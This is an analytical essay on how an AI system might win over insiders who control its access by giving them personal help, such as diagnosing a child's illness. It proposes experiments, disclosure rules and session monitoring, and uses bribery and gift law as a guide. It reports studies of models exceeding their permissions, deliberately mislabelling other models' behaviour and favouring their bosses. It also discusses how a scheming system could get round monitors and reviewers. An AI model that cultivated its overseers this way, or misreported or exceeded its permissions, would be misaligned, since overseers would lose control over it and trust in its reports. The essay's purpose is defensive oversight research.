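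Developers' tests in 2026 cover related risks. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, the safety report published with the model, Anthropic describes a test of influence campaigns and calls the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated. OpenAI tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what they had permission to do. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases when it ran without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Neither test measures whether a model would try to win over the person who grants permission.

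An experiment could directly measure whether models make such offers. A model would do a simulated job alongside a volunteer who mentions an invented problem, such as a sick relative. The researchers would vary whether the model needs more access to finish the job and whether the volunteer can grant it. The model could always request access formally, so it would never have to rely on a favour. The researchers would count how often the model offered help beyond what the volunteer had asked for. The results might look like these invented ones.

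| | Model needs access | Model doesn't need access |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer can grant it | 50% | 30% |
| Volunteer can't grant it | 32% | 30% |

General kindness explains the 30 per cent. Needing access adds 2 percentage points when the volunteer can't grant it and 20 when the volunteer can, so 18 points depend on the volunteer's power to grant access. That 18-point difference would be much better evidence of a purpose than the help itself. The researchers should also record whether the model ever made its help conditional on getting access.

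Lynch and colleagues used a similar comparison to show that models sometimes mislabel other models' behaviour on purpose. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 whether another model had followed its instructions, when that model had refused on ethical grounds. Opus 4.8 gave the wrong answer in 74.4 per cent of cases when the correct answer would help train future models not to refuse. When the researchers reversed that consequence, the rate fell to 3.3 per cent.

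The experiment would need many more than the 20 runs per model that Lynch and colleagues used for most of their scenarios. A model that made an improper offer in 5 per cent of runs would have about a 36 per cent chance of making none in 20 runs. Distinguishing a 5 per cent rate from a 10 per cent rate would take roughly 430 runs in each group. An AI could play the volunteer in most runs, and a smaller trial with people could check the results.

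### Favouring the boss without a plan

So and Imas (2026) found in *Loyalty Capture* that a model may favour the person it reports to even when nobody asks it to. They had eight models, mostly small or older ones, advise a fictional company on whether to cut spending on research or marketing. The chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if the year's operating income reached $9.8 million. In half the runs the company was on course to exceed the target slightly, and in the other half it was $30,000 short, so a cut could secure the bonus. The researchers told every model to be objective and kept the facts about the investment the same, but changed whom the model reported to and addressed.

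| The model reported to | Extra share of the budget cut when the bonus was at stake |
|---|---|
| The chief executive | 8.1 percentage points |
| The board | 3.5 percentage points |
| An outside auditor | 4.3 percentage points |

The models recommended larger cuts whoever they reported to, and some concern about missing a target is reasonable. The sign of loyalty is the additional 3.8 points when they reported to the chief executive rather than the auditor. This gap could be chance (p = 0.065), though the gap between the chief executive and the other two combined was clearer (p = 0.027). The pattern did not appear when the decision couldn't affect the bonus.

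A follow-up with four models gave stronger evidence. The models always reported to the chief executive, but the bonus went either to him or to another executive. The prospect of a bonus raised the cut they recommended by 12.2 points when it would go to the chief executive and by 4.2 points when it would go to the other executive. An explicit warning that the bonus was a conflict of interest and must not influence the advice removed about four-fifths of the effect.

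Three of the eight models in the main experiment, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed no significant tendency to help the chief executive get his bonus. The other five did, though So and Imas don't claim that these models intended to win his favour. But an executive who receives a bonus thanks to an AI's advice has a reason to keep that AI, whether or not the AI intended this.

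Ordinary helpfulness could affect the engineer in the same way. Developers train models to give answers that people like, so the system may have named her son's disease because it helps everyone, and later asked for access because a routine task required it. She connects the two events even though the system does not, and she checks the request less carefully. Flattery could have a similar effect by making her trust the system's judgement and her own too much. Developers can reduce flattery. Anthropic reports in its system card for Sonnet 5 that the model is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6.

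Help without a corrupt purpose isn't an inducement, and the distinction affects which remedy is likely to work. If the engineer's employer reassigned her approvals to somebody else, a scheming system might adapt, perhaps by befriending that person. A merely helpful system would carry on as before, so reassigning the approvals would be more likely to work. Training a model not to scheme wouldn't reduce the engineer's gratitude for honest help.

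### Help as evidence of intent

A sceptic would say that these systems are meant to help people. Models help even when they can expect nothing back. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, gave pairs of AI agents separate programming tasks and told them to send certain changes through a reviewer. When the reviewer was unavailable, agents made unreviewed changes for their partners in 58.8 per cent of runs. The agents shared no reward, and the partner could not return the favour. Helpfulness without any scheme is therefore a plausible explanation for most favours from an AI, including some that break a rule. In further tests on one model, telling it to change only what its own task required stopped the favours completely.

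A simple calculation supports the sceptic. Suppose one system in 1,000 is scheming, and a scheming system would help with a sick child 99 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for an honest one. After the engineer gets help, the chance that her system is scheming rises only from 0.1 to 0.11 per cent. An employer who treated such help as suspicious would almost always be wrong, and might discourage parents from seeking advice their children need.

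Years of kind and accurate help can't show that an AI system is honest, because a scheming one would probably have behaved the same way. Help that depended on what an engineer could approve would be more telling evidence. For example, the system's advice might become less generous after she moved to a job with no authority over it.

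## Gift rules and the traces that help leaves outside the conversation

Under bribery law, a bribe doesn't have to be money, so a diagnosis could count as one. Whether the one the engineer received was a bribe depends on what she agreed to when she accepted it, and it may also matter that it came from a machine.

### Anything of value

The main US bribery statute, the U.S. Code's *Bribery of public officials and witnesses*, makes it a crime for a public official to corruptly accept "anything of value" in return for breaking an official duty or being influenced in an official act. The benefit can go to somebody else, such as the official's child. The maximum prison sentence is 15 years, and a fine can reach three times the benefit's value, which would be hard to calculate if the benefit were a diagnosis. Officials who accept a reward for an official act without bargaining for it commit a lesser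 offence, with a maximum sentence of two years.

Bribery requires an exchange, as in a contract, according to the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 2044 Particular Elements*, though prosecutors can prove one from a pattern of payments and official acts. The engineer agreed to nothing when she got the diagnosis, because the system hadn't asked for anything yet. A year of alternating favours and approvals might be enough to prove an exchange. But the federal bribery statute covers only people who act for the federal government, so it usually doesn't apply to an engineer at a private developer, though many states have their own laws against bribing private employees.

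The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), which bans bribes to foreign officials, also covers "anything of value". The Justice Department's *A Resource Guide to the U.S. Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* explains that the law sets no minimum value because the offense depends on the intent to corrupt. Past cases have involved school fees for officials' children, a country club membership and donations to a castle restoration charity that an official ran. The guide lists some signs of a proper gift: the giver is open about it, records it, gives it only to show esteem or gratitude, and breaks no local law. A diagnosis that an AI system gives in a recorded work session would seem to meet most of these conditions, whatever the system's motive.

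The UK's *Bribery Act 2010* covers any "financial or other advantage", and its official notes leave the meaning of that phrase to common sense. The Act applies to private employees as well as officials if their work involves a duty of good faith or impartiality or a position of trust. Failing to act can also count as improper conduct, so the Act could cover an employee who stays silent.

One of the Act's offences fits the engineer's case better than anything in the US statute. People can commit it if they perform a duty improperly "in consequence of" accepting an advantage, even if they don't realise it is improper. Read literally, the offence could apply to an engineer in London who skips her checks out of gratitude for a diagnosis she received a month earlier. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the diagnosis caused the lapse.

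### What federal employees may accept

Gift rules for US federal employees also cover benefits that come with no request. The eCFR's *§ 2635.203 Definitions*, part of the online edition of federal regulations, defines a gift as any favour, service or other item with monetary value. A gift to an employee's child counts if the employee knows about it and goes along. The rules restrict gifts from anyone who wants something from the employee's agency, and gifts that the employee would not have received without their official position. Testing whether an AI's help depends on the recipient's authority would involve much the same comparison, between the help given with that authority and without it.

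eCFR's *§ 2635.204 Exceptions to the prohibition for acceptance of certain gifts* lets employees accept unsolicited gifts worth up to $20 per occasion and $50 a year from one source, but not cash. They can also accept up to $100 a year of informational materials related to their work. Benefits open to the public don't count as gifts at all. This exclusion fits the earlier formula, in which help that the engineer could get from a public model has no power to tempt her. But a computer company can't offer a discount only to the officials who buy computers, because it has picked them for their authority.

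A gift's value is what a member of the public would expect to pay for it. A pair of shoes that costs $17 to make and sells for $100 is a $100 gift, so the few cents of computing behind a diagnosis wouldn't matter. For a seat in a private stadium box, which has no ticket price, the employee has to use the price of the most expensive public tickets and add the value of any food or other benefits. Outsiders can't buy access to an internal model either, but pricing its diagnosis at a top specialist's fee would undervalue it if no specialist would have thought of the disease.

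### Jobs for officials' relatives

From 2006, bankers at JPMorgan's Hong Kong subsidiary ran what they called the Sons and Daughters Program, which hired people recommended by clients and Chinese officials. The bankers later gave priority to candidates linked to upcoming deals, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, in *JPMorgan's Investment Bank In Hong Kong Agrees To Pay $72 Million Penalty*. One official told a banker that hiring a particular candidate would strongly affect the bank's role in a state-owned company's share offering. Staff in New York found the candidate unqualified, so senior bankers created a new job for the candidate, and the bank got a leading role in the offering.

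The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, reported in *JPMorgan Chase Paying $264 Million to Settle FCPA Charges* (2016) that the bank hired about 100 people over seven years at the request of foreign officials and earned more than $100 million in revenue as a result. Of the $264 million, $72 million went to the Justice Department, about $130 million to the SEC and $61.9 million to the Federal Reserve. Six employees left the bank, and it disciplined another 23.

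The relatives received ordinary entry-level salaries, often for work as minor as proofreading. The officials' own bank accounts need not have shown anything, but the bankers kept spreadsheets titled "Referral Hires vs Revenue", which listed each favour beside the revenue it had brought in. An AI developer could similarly compare its recorded sessions with its log of approvals.

### Stock tips as gifts

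US law also treats some stock tips as gifts. In *Dirks v. SEC* (1983), the Supreme Court held that people who trade on an insider's tip are liable only if the insider breached a duty by tipping them for personal benefit, and they knew or should have known of the breach. The Congressional Research Service's *Insider Trading* (2021) explains that a gift of information to "a trading relative or friend" can satisfy this test, because it resembles trading on the information and giving away the profits. The source in *Dirks* wanted to expose a fraud, so the analyst who passed on the information wasn't liable.

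The Court confirmed the point in 2016 in *Salman v. United States*. Maher Kara, a banker at Citigroup, gave confidential information to his brother, who passed it to Bassam Salman, Maher's brother-in-law. Salman made hundreds of thousands of dollars and received a three-year prison sentence. He argued that Maher had gained nothing financially from the tips. Howe's *Opinion analysis* reports that the Court unanimously rejected that argument because the gift itself was enough.

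In 2017 a federal appeals court dropped the requirement that the recipient be a friend or relative, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Latest Chapter in Insider Trading Law*. The court replaced that opinion with a narrower one in 2018.

If an AI system tells the engineer about a merger, there may be no human tipper. A machine can't owe a legal duty, so a case based on *Dirks* could fail. Prosecutors would have a better argument under the misappropriation theory, which the Supreme Court accepted in 1997. It covers people who trade on information they had a duty to keep confidential, and a duty to the source is enough. An engineer who has promised to protect her employer's secrets would break that promise by trading on them, however she learned them.

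A pending case may test how far this theory extends. Prosecutors allege that Justin Jennings, a former professional footballer, made over $2.7 million by trading on information from his partner's work laptop without her knowledge. Nobody tipped him. The law firm O'Melveny's *Insider Trading by Personal Betrayal* (2026) explains that the case depends on a broad view of which relationships create a duty. A data centre guard who learned a stranger's secret from an AI might have no such relationship with that stranger.

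### When the giver is an AI

Recent legal writing on AI and inside information focuses on the firms that use the models. Skadden's *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information* (2026) notes that brokers and investment advisers need procedures to prevent misuse of such information even if nobody trades on it, and raises the question of how they should control what a model can access. *Artificial Insider* (2026), a law review article, has the same focus and recommends further study of publicly traded companies. No court seems to have ruled on an AI that did an insider a favour, so the wording of the rules is the best guide for now.

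| Rule | Whom it binds | Does it matter that the giver is an AI? |
|---|---|---|
| US bribery statute, official's offence | People who act for the federal government | Probably not, since the offence names no giver, but there must be an exchange |
| UK Bribery Act, recipient's offences | People in public or private work with a duty of good faith, impartiality or trust | Probably not |
| FCPA | People and companies that bribe foreign officials | Yes, because it punishes the giver |
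| Federal gift rules | Employees of the executive branch | Yes, because the giver must be a "person", which includes a company |
| *Dirks* test for tips | People who trade on a tip | Probably, because a tipper must have broken a duty |
| Misappropriation theory | People who owe the source confidentiality | Probably not |
| Employment contract and access rules | The developer's staff and contractors | No |

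Rules that depend on what the giver did are therefore the hardest to apply when the giver is an AI. The engineer's own duties still apply. If her job requires her to check each request on its merits, she breaks that duty by approving one out of gratitude, whether to a colleague or a machine.

An AI giver is also unusual in that it can belong to the recipient's own employer. Federal gift rules exclude anything the government pays for or obtains under a contract, so an official who gets tax advice from a model licensed by their agency has probably received no gift, even if the model gave the advice to win them over. Another rule narrows this gap by barring employees from keeping benefits earned through government spending, such as a free briefcase that comes with an order of paper.

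At a private developer, staff could mistake help from the company's own system for a perk of the job. The company can prevent this with a written policy that the system has no authority to reward staff, and that nobody may consider its help when deciding what it can access.

It would be hard to punish anyone for giving the favour if no person had told the system to do it. A British company can commit an offence by failing to prevent bribery, but only if someone associated with it bribes someone to win business or a business advantage for the company. The offence doesn't cover a system that corrupts its developer's staff to get more access for itself.

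### Traces by kind of help

Successful help often changes something outside the conversation. The table shows where a change might appear and who could see it under typical American rules. Nobody seems to have measured how often these changes have innocent causes, so the last column is based on judgement.

| Help | Trace outside the conversation | Who can lawfully see it | How often the cause is innocent |
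|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | Trades and gains in a brokerage account | The broker, tax authorities and regulators; the employer if staff have agreed to share statements | Nearly always, although a large bet just before a merger announcement is more suspicious |
| Legal | A lawsuit, custody case or immigration application; usually nothing for a contract review | Anyone, for most civil cases; far fewer people for immigration files and many family cases | Nearly always, since such cases are common and lawyers or public chatbots can help with them |
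| Career | A promotion, a new job or unusually good work | The employer, for promotions and work files; anyone, for a public profile | Nearly always for a new job; less often for a sudden change in the quality of someone's work |
| Software | An app, a registered company or published code | Anyone, once it is public | Nearly always, since many engineers have side projects and use public models to write code |
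| Medical | A test, diagnosis, prescription or insurance claim | The patient or parents, doctors and the insurer; the employer only in narrow circumstances | Almost always |

Investment gains leave the most useful trace because they come with dates and amounts. But an employer can see at most the accounts that its staff declare. In a May complaint, the SEC (2026) alleges that a group made millions of dollars from confidential information, partly through accounts in other people's names. Regulators can compare trades across many accounts, so a developer with good reason for suspicion should refer the case to them.

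Medical records are the least useful. A prescription for the engineer's son wouldn't show who first thought of the test. An employer that searched its staff's insurance claims for sick children would probably break the law and would certainly lose the staff's trust.

None of these traces is good evidence alone, but they can help when investigators compare them with what the insider did at work. Suppose a developer has 2,000 insiders. In one year, 40 of them make an unusual trading gain, and 100 approve a request without the required reason. If the two things are unrelated, about two people will be on both lists by chance. An investigator can examine two cases carefully, whereas checking all 40 traders would mostly mean investigating people who were just lucky.

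### A rule for reporting help

Only the engineer knows both that the system helped her son and that she now decides what it can access. A developer could ask its insiders to report such conflicts under a rule like this one.

1. Report personal help from any AI system that you approve, review, guard or could shut down, once a professional would have charged more than $500 for the year's help.
2. Whatever the value, report help with a serious illness, a tip about a particular company's shares, work you presented as your own, and any help that the system linked to a request.
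3. Report within ten working days to a confidential officer outside your line of management. Give the date and the kind of help, but no medical or family details.
4. The officer will pass your decisions about that system to a colleague for 90 days. Your pay and position will not change.
5. You will face no penalty for accepting help that you report on time, even if you asked for it. This protection doesn't cover damaging acts, such as approving access the system shouldn't have.

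Help from a public model on a personal account is exempt, as benefits open to the public are under the federal rules. The threshold is higher than the federal $20 because $20 buys only four minutes of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour. If a $20 threshold led each of 2,000 insiders to file a report every week, the officer would receive about 100,000 reports a year. At ten minutes each, handling them would take nearly 17,000 hours, or roughly nine full-time jobs. Two reports per person a year would take about 670 hours, a third of one job.

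The promise of no penalty has a federal precedent. An employee who promptly deals with an improper gift "will not be deemed to have improperly accepted" it, according to FindLaw's copy of the regulation. But this applies only to unsolicited gifts, and the engineer raised her son's illness herself. The federal rule also requires employees to pay the market value of a favour or service, and doing the giver a favour later doesn't count as payment. The engineer can't return a diagnosis, and paying for it might not make her less grateful, so the no-penalty rule moves her decisions to someone else instead.

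Ninety days is arbitrary, and a parent may be grateful for years, so the officer should be able to extend it. A scheming system might also help a strict reviewer in order to have her replaced, so the officer should choose her replacement at random from people who don't use the system.

### Whether disclosure works

JPMorgan's disclosure procedure failed. Bankers filled in compliance questionnaires about the hires from a template with ready-made answers, including that there was "no expected benefit". Compliance staff also drafted and altered questionnaires that left out the real purpose. According to the SEC, the bank denied none of the referral requests. A developer's form should therefore ask for facts, such as which of the system's requests are waiting for the insider's decision, instead of asking her to confirm that she is impartial. The officer who reads the form shouldn't depend on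 the system or report to anyone who wants the system's requests approved quickly.

Leniency doesn't guarantee honesty either. JPMorgan's subsidiary had not reported its conduct voluntarily and in time, and prosecutors took that into account. It still got 25 per cent off the bottom of the recommended range of fines, based on its cooperation, its action against staff and other considerations. If an insider can expect similar leniency after getting caught, she has less reason to come forward early.

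Even an honest report may not make a decision fairer. In the Munich experiment on gifts, decision makers favoured the giver just as much when their clients knew everything. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers. Advisers who earned more when the estimates were high exaggerated more if they had to disclose that incentive, perhaps because they felt the warning gave them permission. An engineer who reports the diagnosis and keeps her post as approver might likewise feel she has done her duty and check the next request less carefully. These results support giving the decision to someone else as soon as she reports.

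Disclosure can still help other people investigate. DeJong and colleagues could link doctors' prescriptions to free meals only because drug companies had reported the payments. If enough insiders reported the help they received, a developer could use its register to compare their approvals before and after.

There seems to be no study of a register for help from an AI, but a developer could estimate how complete its own was by checking it against a sample of recorded sessions. If 50 operators in the sample had received help they should have reported, and only ten were in the register, the register would be missing four cases out of five.

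## Flagging personal help in recorded conversations with an AI

An employer can search the recordings of insiders' sessions with an AI system for signs of personal help, without waiting for insiders to report it. Any suspect conversations would be scattered among many thousands in which somebody just wanted advice. Software can do most of the sorting, but it will wrongly flag some conversations, and those will be about illnesses, debts and marriages.

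### From the recording to the reviewer

A search could follow these steps, shown here with the engineer's case.

1. Record the session. The company keeps the conversation, the system's actions and the date, and links all sessions with the same operator.
2. Sort work from personal matters. A language model labels every message and picks out the ones about her son.
3. Estimate what the help is worth. The model judges what a professional would charge and whether she could have got the same help elsewhere.
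4. Check who raised the matter. The software looks for the first mention of the boy's illness, which may be several sessions back. In this case the engineer raised it.
5. Compare the help with her duties and later decisions. She approves the system's access requests, and a month later it asks for a server it has no reason to use.
6. Send the case to a human reviewer, who decides whether the request was justified and whether anyone needs to talk to her.

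The first four steps could finish on the day of the diagnosis, but the fifth has to wait for the request. The software should therefore repeat the comparison whenever the system makes an unusual request, and hold that request until the reviewer has seen it. A flag that arrives after the engineer has approved the server can only help the investigation.

### How well models sort work from personal use

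The second step is the best tested, because AI companies use the same method to study their customers. A language model reads a conversation and labels it, following an instruction that can be very short. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) uses one to determine whether the user's last message is likely to be part of a job. A request to rewrite a complaint to HR counts as work, but a question about whether ice helps with pimples does not.

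In 2025, Aaron Chatterji and colleagues used automatic labels in what was then the largest study of consumer use of ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, the researchers did not read users' messages. They found that 27 per cent of use was for work, down from about 50 per cent a year earlier.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, checked a model's labels against 194 conversations that people had labelled by hand. It measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that allows for lucky matches:

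κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.82 for the choice between work, coursework and personal use. If the labels would match by chance half the time, they agreed in 91 per cent of cases.

The same study's labels for what users wanted from the conversation were much less reliable, with a kappa of 0.55. Only 35 per cent of the conversations labelled "expressing", which means sharing something without asking a question or setting a task, were labelled correctly. An operator who mentions a sick child without asking for anything fits this label, so a monitor that relied on it would often be wrong about her.

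For its January report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) had the model label a million conversations from November 2025. It compared Claude's labels with a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts that users had shared as feedback, and described Claude's as "directionally accurate". Labels of that quality can show that personal use is rising, but they aren't accurate enough to support an accusation against one person.

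Anthropic's March 2026 report found more personal use, partly because many students were on holiday and more casual users had signed up. Its June 2026 report gives separate figures for weekdays and weekends and includes Cowork, a product for longer tasks. The best workplace figures come from *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which studied Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an assistant that companies provide to their staff.

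| Product | Period | Personal share of use |
|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | November 2025 | 35% |
| Claude.ai | February 2026 | 42% |
| Claude chat and Cowork, weekdays | Spring 2026 | About 35% |
| Claude chat and Cowork, weekends | Spring 2026 | Just under 50% |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat | Reported in May 2026 | About 10% |

An AI developer's internal assistant probably resembles Microsoft's product more than a consumer chatbot. A monitor also shouldn't treat a rise in personal use as suspicious because, given the weekend figures, it might flag people just for working on Saturdays.

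A study can report accurate percentages even if it mislabels some conversations, but finding an inducement requires a correct label for every conversation. To classify what people wanted, Counts and colleagues picked one user message at random from each conversation and gave the model three others as context. If the engineer sends 60 messages in a session and three are about her son, this method has a 5 per cent chance of picking one of the three. An employer trying to detect personal help has to label every message.

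Some kinds of help are hard to label even then. In the June report, Anthropic classified more than 80 per cent of conversations that produced guidance as personal. But plans and strategies were 44 per cent work and 49 per cent personal, and translations were 42 per cent work and 44 per cent personal. A translated letter might be for a customer or for an immigration office. Software is probably the hardest case at an AI developer, because code for an engineer's own start-up can look just like code for her job. The monitor would have to compare the code with the projects she is supposed to be working on.

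Labelling a personal conversation as work is also a worse error than the reverse. Suppose staff have a million conversations a year, of which 100,000 are personal, and the model mislabels 5 per cent of each kind. It passes on 95,000 personal conversations and 45,000 about work. The extra work conversations take some computing to process, but the later steps can discard most of them. The 5,000 personal conversations labelled as work never reach those steps, so the employer should tell the model to choose "personal" when in doubt.

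### Putting a value on the help

Anthropic's January report suggests a way to carry out the third step. Claude estimated how long a competent professional would need for each task without AI. The average was 1.8 hours for personal life and everyday tasks and 3.3 hours for software development. At $100 an hour, the average personal favour is worth about $180. Claude also judged that users could have done 96 per cent of the personal tasks without help, compared with 82 per cent of the software tasks. By that measure, most people have a good legitimate alternative to the personal help they get, and the employer can ignore that help.

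Working time and the amount of computing are both poor guides to the value of a diagnosis. An expert who happened to think of the right disease could name it in a minute. Anthropic, which warns that none of its measures is exact, found that in work conversations, building an app used more than three times as much text as the median conversation, while an explanation used about a fifth as much. A diagnosis is a kind of explanation, so a monitor that flagged sessions that used a lot of computing would miss it. The estimate therefore needs exceptions for serious illness and inside information, like those in the reporting rule for insiders, that apply whatever the price or length of the answer.

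### Signs of an inducement

Five signs can help to separate an inducement from ordinary help, though each of them also has innocent explanations.

| Sign | Why it may matter | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The AI starts it | The system may be looking for something to offer | The operator mentioned the problem in an earlier session |
| The help far exceeds the request | A large favour may create a larger debt | The model gives long answers to everyone |
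| The AI suggests secrecy | Honest help rarely needs hiding | People often have good reason to keep an illness private at work |
| A request follows | The system may want something in return | The system makes requests every day as part of its job |
| The recipient holds a sensitive post | The system has something to gain | Many operators hold such posts |

Secrecy is probably the strongest sign if the monitor defines it carefully. Advising someone not to tell her manager about a pregnancy yet may be sensible, but suggesting that she hide the model's help is much harder to justify.

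A later access request is weak evidence of an inducement by itself, because an engineer who handles 20 a month will receive one soon after almost any conversation. The monitor should look for a request that the AI's assigned work doesn't explain.

On the day of the diagnosis, the engineer's case shows only one of the five signs, which is that she holds a sensitive position. A monitor that flagged her that day would also have to flag every other approver who asked about a sick child. The useful sign appears only with the request for the server.

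### Why most flags would be false

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a developer's 2,000 operators each have 50 personal conversations a year with its AI system, or 100,000 in total, and 10 of these contain an inducement. A first flag catches 90 per cent of the inducements but also wrongly marks 1 per cent of harmless conversations as suspicious (false positives). The monitor then looks for a second, independent sign, which is present in 80 per cent of the correctly flagged conversations and 5 per cent of the false positives.

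| | Inducements | Harmless conversations | Share that are inducements |
|---|---|---|---|
| All personal conversations | 10 | 99,990 | 0.01% |
| After the first flag | 9 | About 1,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second sign | About 7 | About 50 | 13% |

With the first sign alone, a reviewer who spends two hours on each case would need about 2,000 hours a year, a full-time job, and would be wrong to suspect the system in more than 99 per cent of cases. Adding the second sign reduces the work to about 115 hours, but seven out of eight of the remaining cases are still harmless, so a flag can justify a closer look but not a punishment.

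The effect on staff looks worse when the employer counts people instead of conversations. If false positives fall at random, an operator with 50 personal conversations a year has a 39 per cent chance of at least one false positive from the first flag. At that rate, the first flag would wrongly identify nearly 800 of the 2,000 operators each year, and about 50 would remain after the second sign.

This improvement depends on the two signs being independent. Suppose the first sign is unusually valuable help and the second is that the help far exceeds the request. Many harmless conversations would show both, such as one where the AI gives a long answer to a short question about cancer. If half of the false alarms also showed the second sign, 500 would remain. A suspicious access request would be a better second sign because it comes from a different record.

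Requiring a third sign as good as the second would leave only two or three false alarms, but the monitor would catch only about six of the original ten inducements. If a missed inducement could lead to stolen model weights, reading another 50 harmless conversations is worthwhile, and the employer should stop at two signs.

The reviewer also can't tell from the number of flags whether the system is scheming. The reviewer gets about 57 cases in a year with 10 inducements and about 50 in a year with none, but chance alone would move the total by about seven from one year to the next. The reviewer therefore has to investigate the individual cases.

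An employer would also struggle to find out whether its monitor catches 90 per cent of inducements. In the example, the first flag leaves one inducement among about 99,000 unflagged conversations. An auditor who read 1,000 of these at random would have a 1 per cent chance of finding it. A better test is to write simulated inducements and run them through the monitor. If it caught 90 out of 100, its true catch rate for inducements of that kind would probably lie between 83 and 94 per cent, though real ones might be harder to spot.

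### Starting from the decision

The employer could also start from suspicious decisions and check the conversations that came before them. Suppose operators approve 100 requests a year without giving the required reason. If each operator has 50 personal conversations a year, or about four a month, checking the month before each of those approvals would mean searching about 400 conversations instead of 100,000. In some cases the reviewer could judge the access request again on its merits, and cancel it if it was wrong, without reading any conversations or learning about the engineer's family.

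This approach would detect a favour only after the favour had produced a result. It also fails when the insider's breach is to stay silent, because there is no decision to start from.

A third approach uses real recordings to compare operators who can approve the system's requests with operators who can't, as in the experiment proposed earlier. In another invented example, each group has 50,000 personal conversations, and the system offers unrequested help in about 2 per cent of them. The standard error of the difference is then about 0.09 percentage points, or somewhat more because one person's conversations resemble each other. A gap of 0.3 points, or 150 conversations, would be clear. Ten inducements would add only 0.02 points, so this comparison could reveal a general tendency but not a few targeted offers. Its great advantage is that nobody has to read a conversation or suspect an operator.

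### What developers monitor now

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a layered monitoring system. It starts with activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. A second model then reviews the monitored model's behaviour, an AI agent investigates, and a further automated investigation follows. People handle the response. The company tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic.

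OpenAI had extended the system after outside testers found gaps. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) reports that when METR's tests began, OpenAI did not monitor reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI now monitors every such run and every evaluation.

The company's monitoring aims to detect misalignment and unauthorised actions by AI agents. Naming a disease for a worried mother is not an unauthorised action, so a monitor that looked only for unauthorised actions would not flag it. A probe might do better if a plan to win her over showed up in the model's internal activity, but someone would have to train and test it for that purpose.

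The number of cases that reach human reviewers seems manageable. In March, an earlier OpenAI monitor used GPT-5.4 Thinking to review the actions and written reasoning of internal coding agents. The monitor had sent about 1,000 conversations to human reviewers, many of them from deliberate tests, and none reached the highest severity level, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Coding Agents Monitoring System Tracks Chain-of-Thought for Misalignment* (2026).

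Developers also use flags to compare models. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison is reliable only if the monitor catches the same share of each model's misbehaviour.

Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, reports another method, in which reasoning models can find previously unknown kinds of misbehaviour from users' reactions. This should work well when an answer annoys or surprises the user. But a parent who has just got the right diagnosis will thank the system, whatever its motive was.

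These methods cover only the channels the company records, so an empty record doesn't rule out that someone received help. A data centre guard who never uses the system at work has no sessions to search, and neither does an operator who gets its help through an unrecorded channel.

The reviewer may also be an AI, as it is in most of OpenAI's layers. It could share the blind spots of the model it reviews, particularly if both come from the same developer. It might also mislabel behaviour on purpose, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in the tests by Lynch and colleagues. An employer can reduce these risks by using a reviewer from another developer and by mixing in cases whose correct labels the employer already knows. It should also have people read a random sample of what the AI reviewer dismissed. They would rarely find a missed inducement, but they could check whether the reviewer's explanations made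 sense.

### Privacy and staff trust

Usage studies protect people by never singling them out. Counts and colleagues worked in what Microsoft calls an "eyes-off" environment, where no researcher could read the raw conversations. Only totals left the environment, each based on at least five users from five customers. A search for inducements could run its first five steps in a similar environment, but in the sixth a reviewer learns someone's name.

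People may not expect another person to read their conversations with an AI. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, Cox (2026) used leaked documents and real prompts to show that people were reading ChatGPT users' conversations to improve OpenAI's models, and that some of these conversations contained sensitive personal information. Researchers in OpenAI's usage study read no messages, as promised, but the promise applied only to that study. An employer should therefore tell its staff every reason why someone might read their sessions, and a promise to use the recordings only for security must exclude using them in performance reviews.

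Health information brings legal risks too. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation treats it as a special category of data, which an employer may use only on a few listed grounds. Consent is a weak ground at work because staff may not feel free to refuse. Counts and colleagues left out data subject to Microsoft's rules on keeping European customers' data in the EU, but a developer with operators in Dublin can't leave those operators out of its security checks.

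In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act limits the medical questions employers can ask staff. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act generally bars employers from seeking an employee's family medical history, which would include the illness of the engineer's son. An employer that learns such a detail by accident has a defence. Software that searches for serious illnesses would make that defence harder to use, so a developer should take legal advice before building the third step.

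The monitor can also collect less. It needs to keep a record of the medical help for at least a month to connect it with the request for server access, but a marker such as "valuable medical help, 3 March" would be enough. Only a small security team outside the engineer's line of management should see the marker. The reviewer could look at the access request first and ask a second person for permission before opening the conversation, though most cases would be closed without anyone opening it.

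Staff might accept flagging if reviewers used it mostly to investigate the AI. A reviewer who tells the engineer "the AI made an odd request, and we're checking it" is asking for her help. If she first hears that somebody has been reading about her son, she will probably stop mentioning him in recorded conversations with the AI, and some of her colleagues will probably stop discussing their families too.

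### Three policies

An employer also has to decide how much an AI may help operators with their private affairs during work sessions. The employer could ban such help, allow it only in a separate recorded service, or allow it everywhere.

| | Ban | Separate recorded service | Allowed everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding inducements | Easy in work sessions, since any personal help breaks the rule | Fairly easy, since little personal help remains in work sessions | Hard, because of the many harmless conversations |
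| Health data | Little in company records | Concentrated in one place with few readers | Scattered through work records |
| Staff trust | Low if people see the ban as petty | Depends on who can read the records | High until staff learn how closely somebody monitors them |
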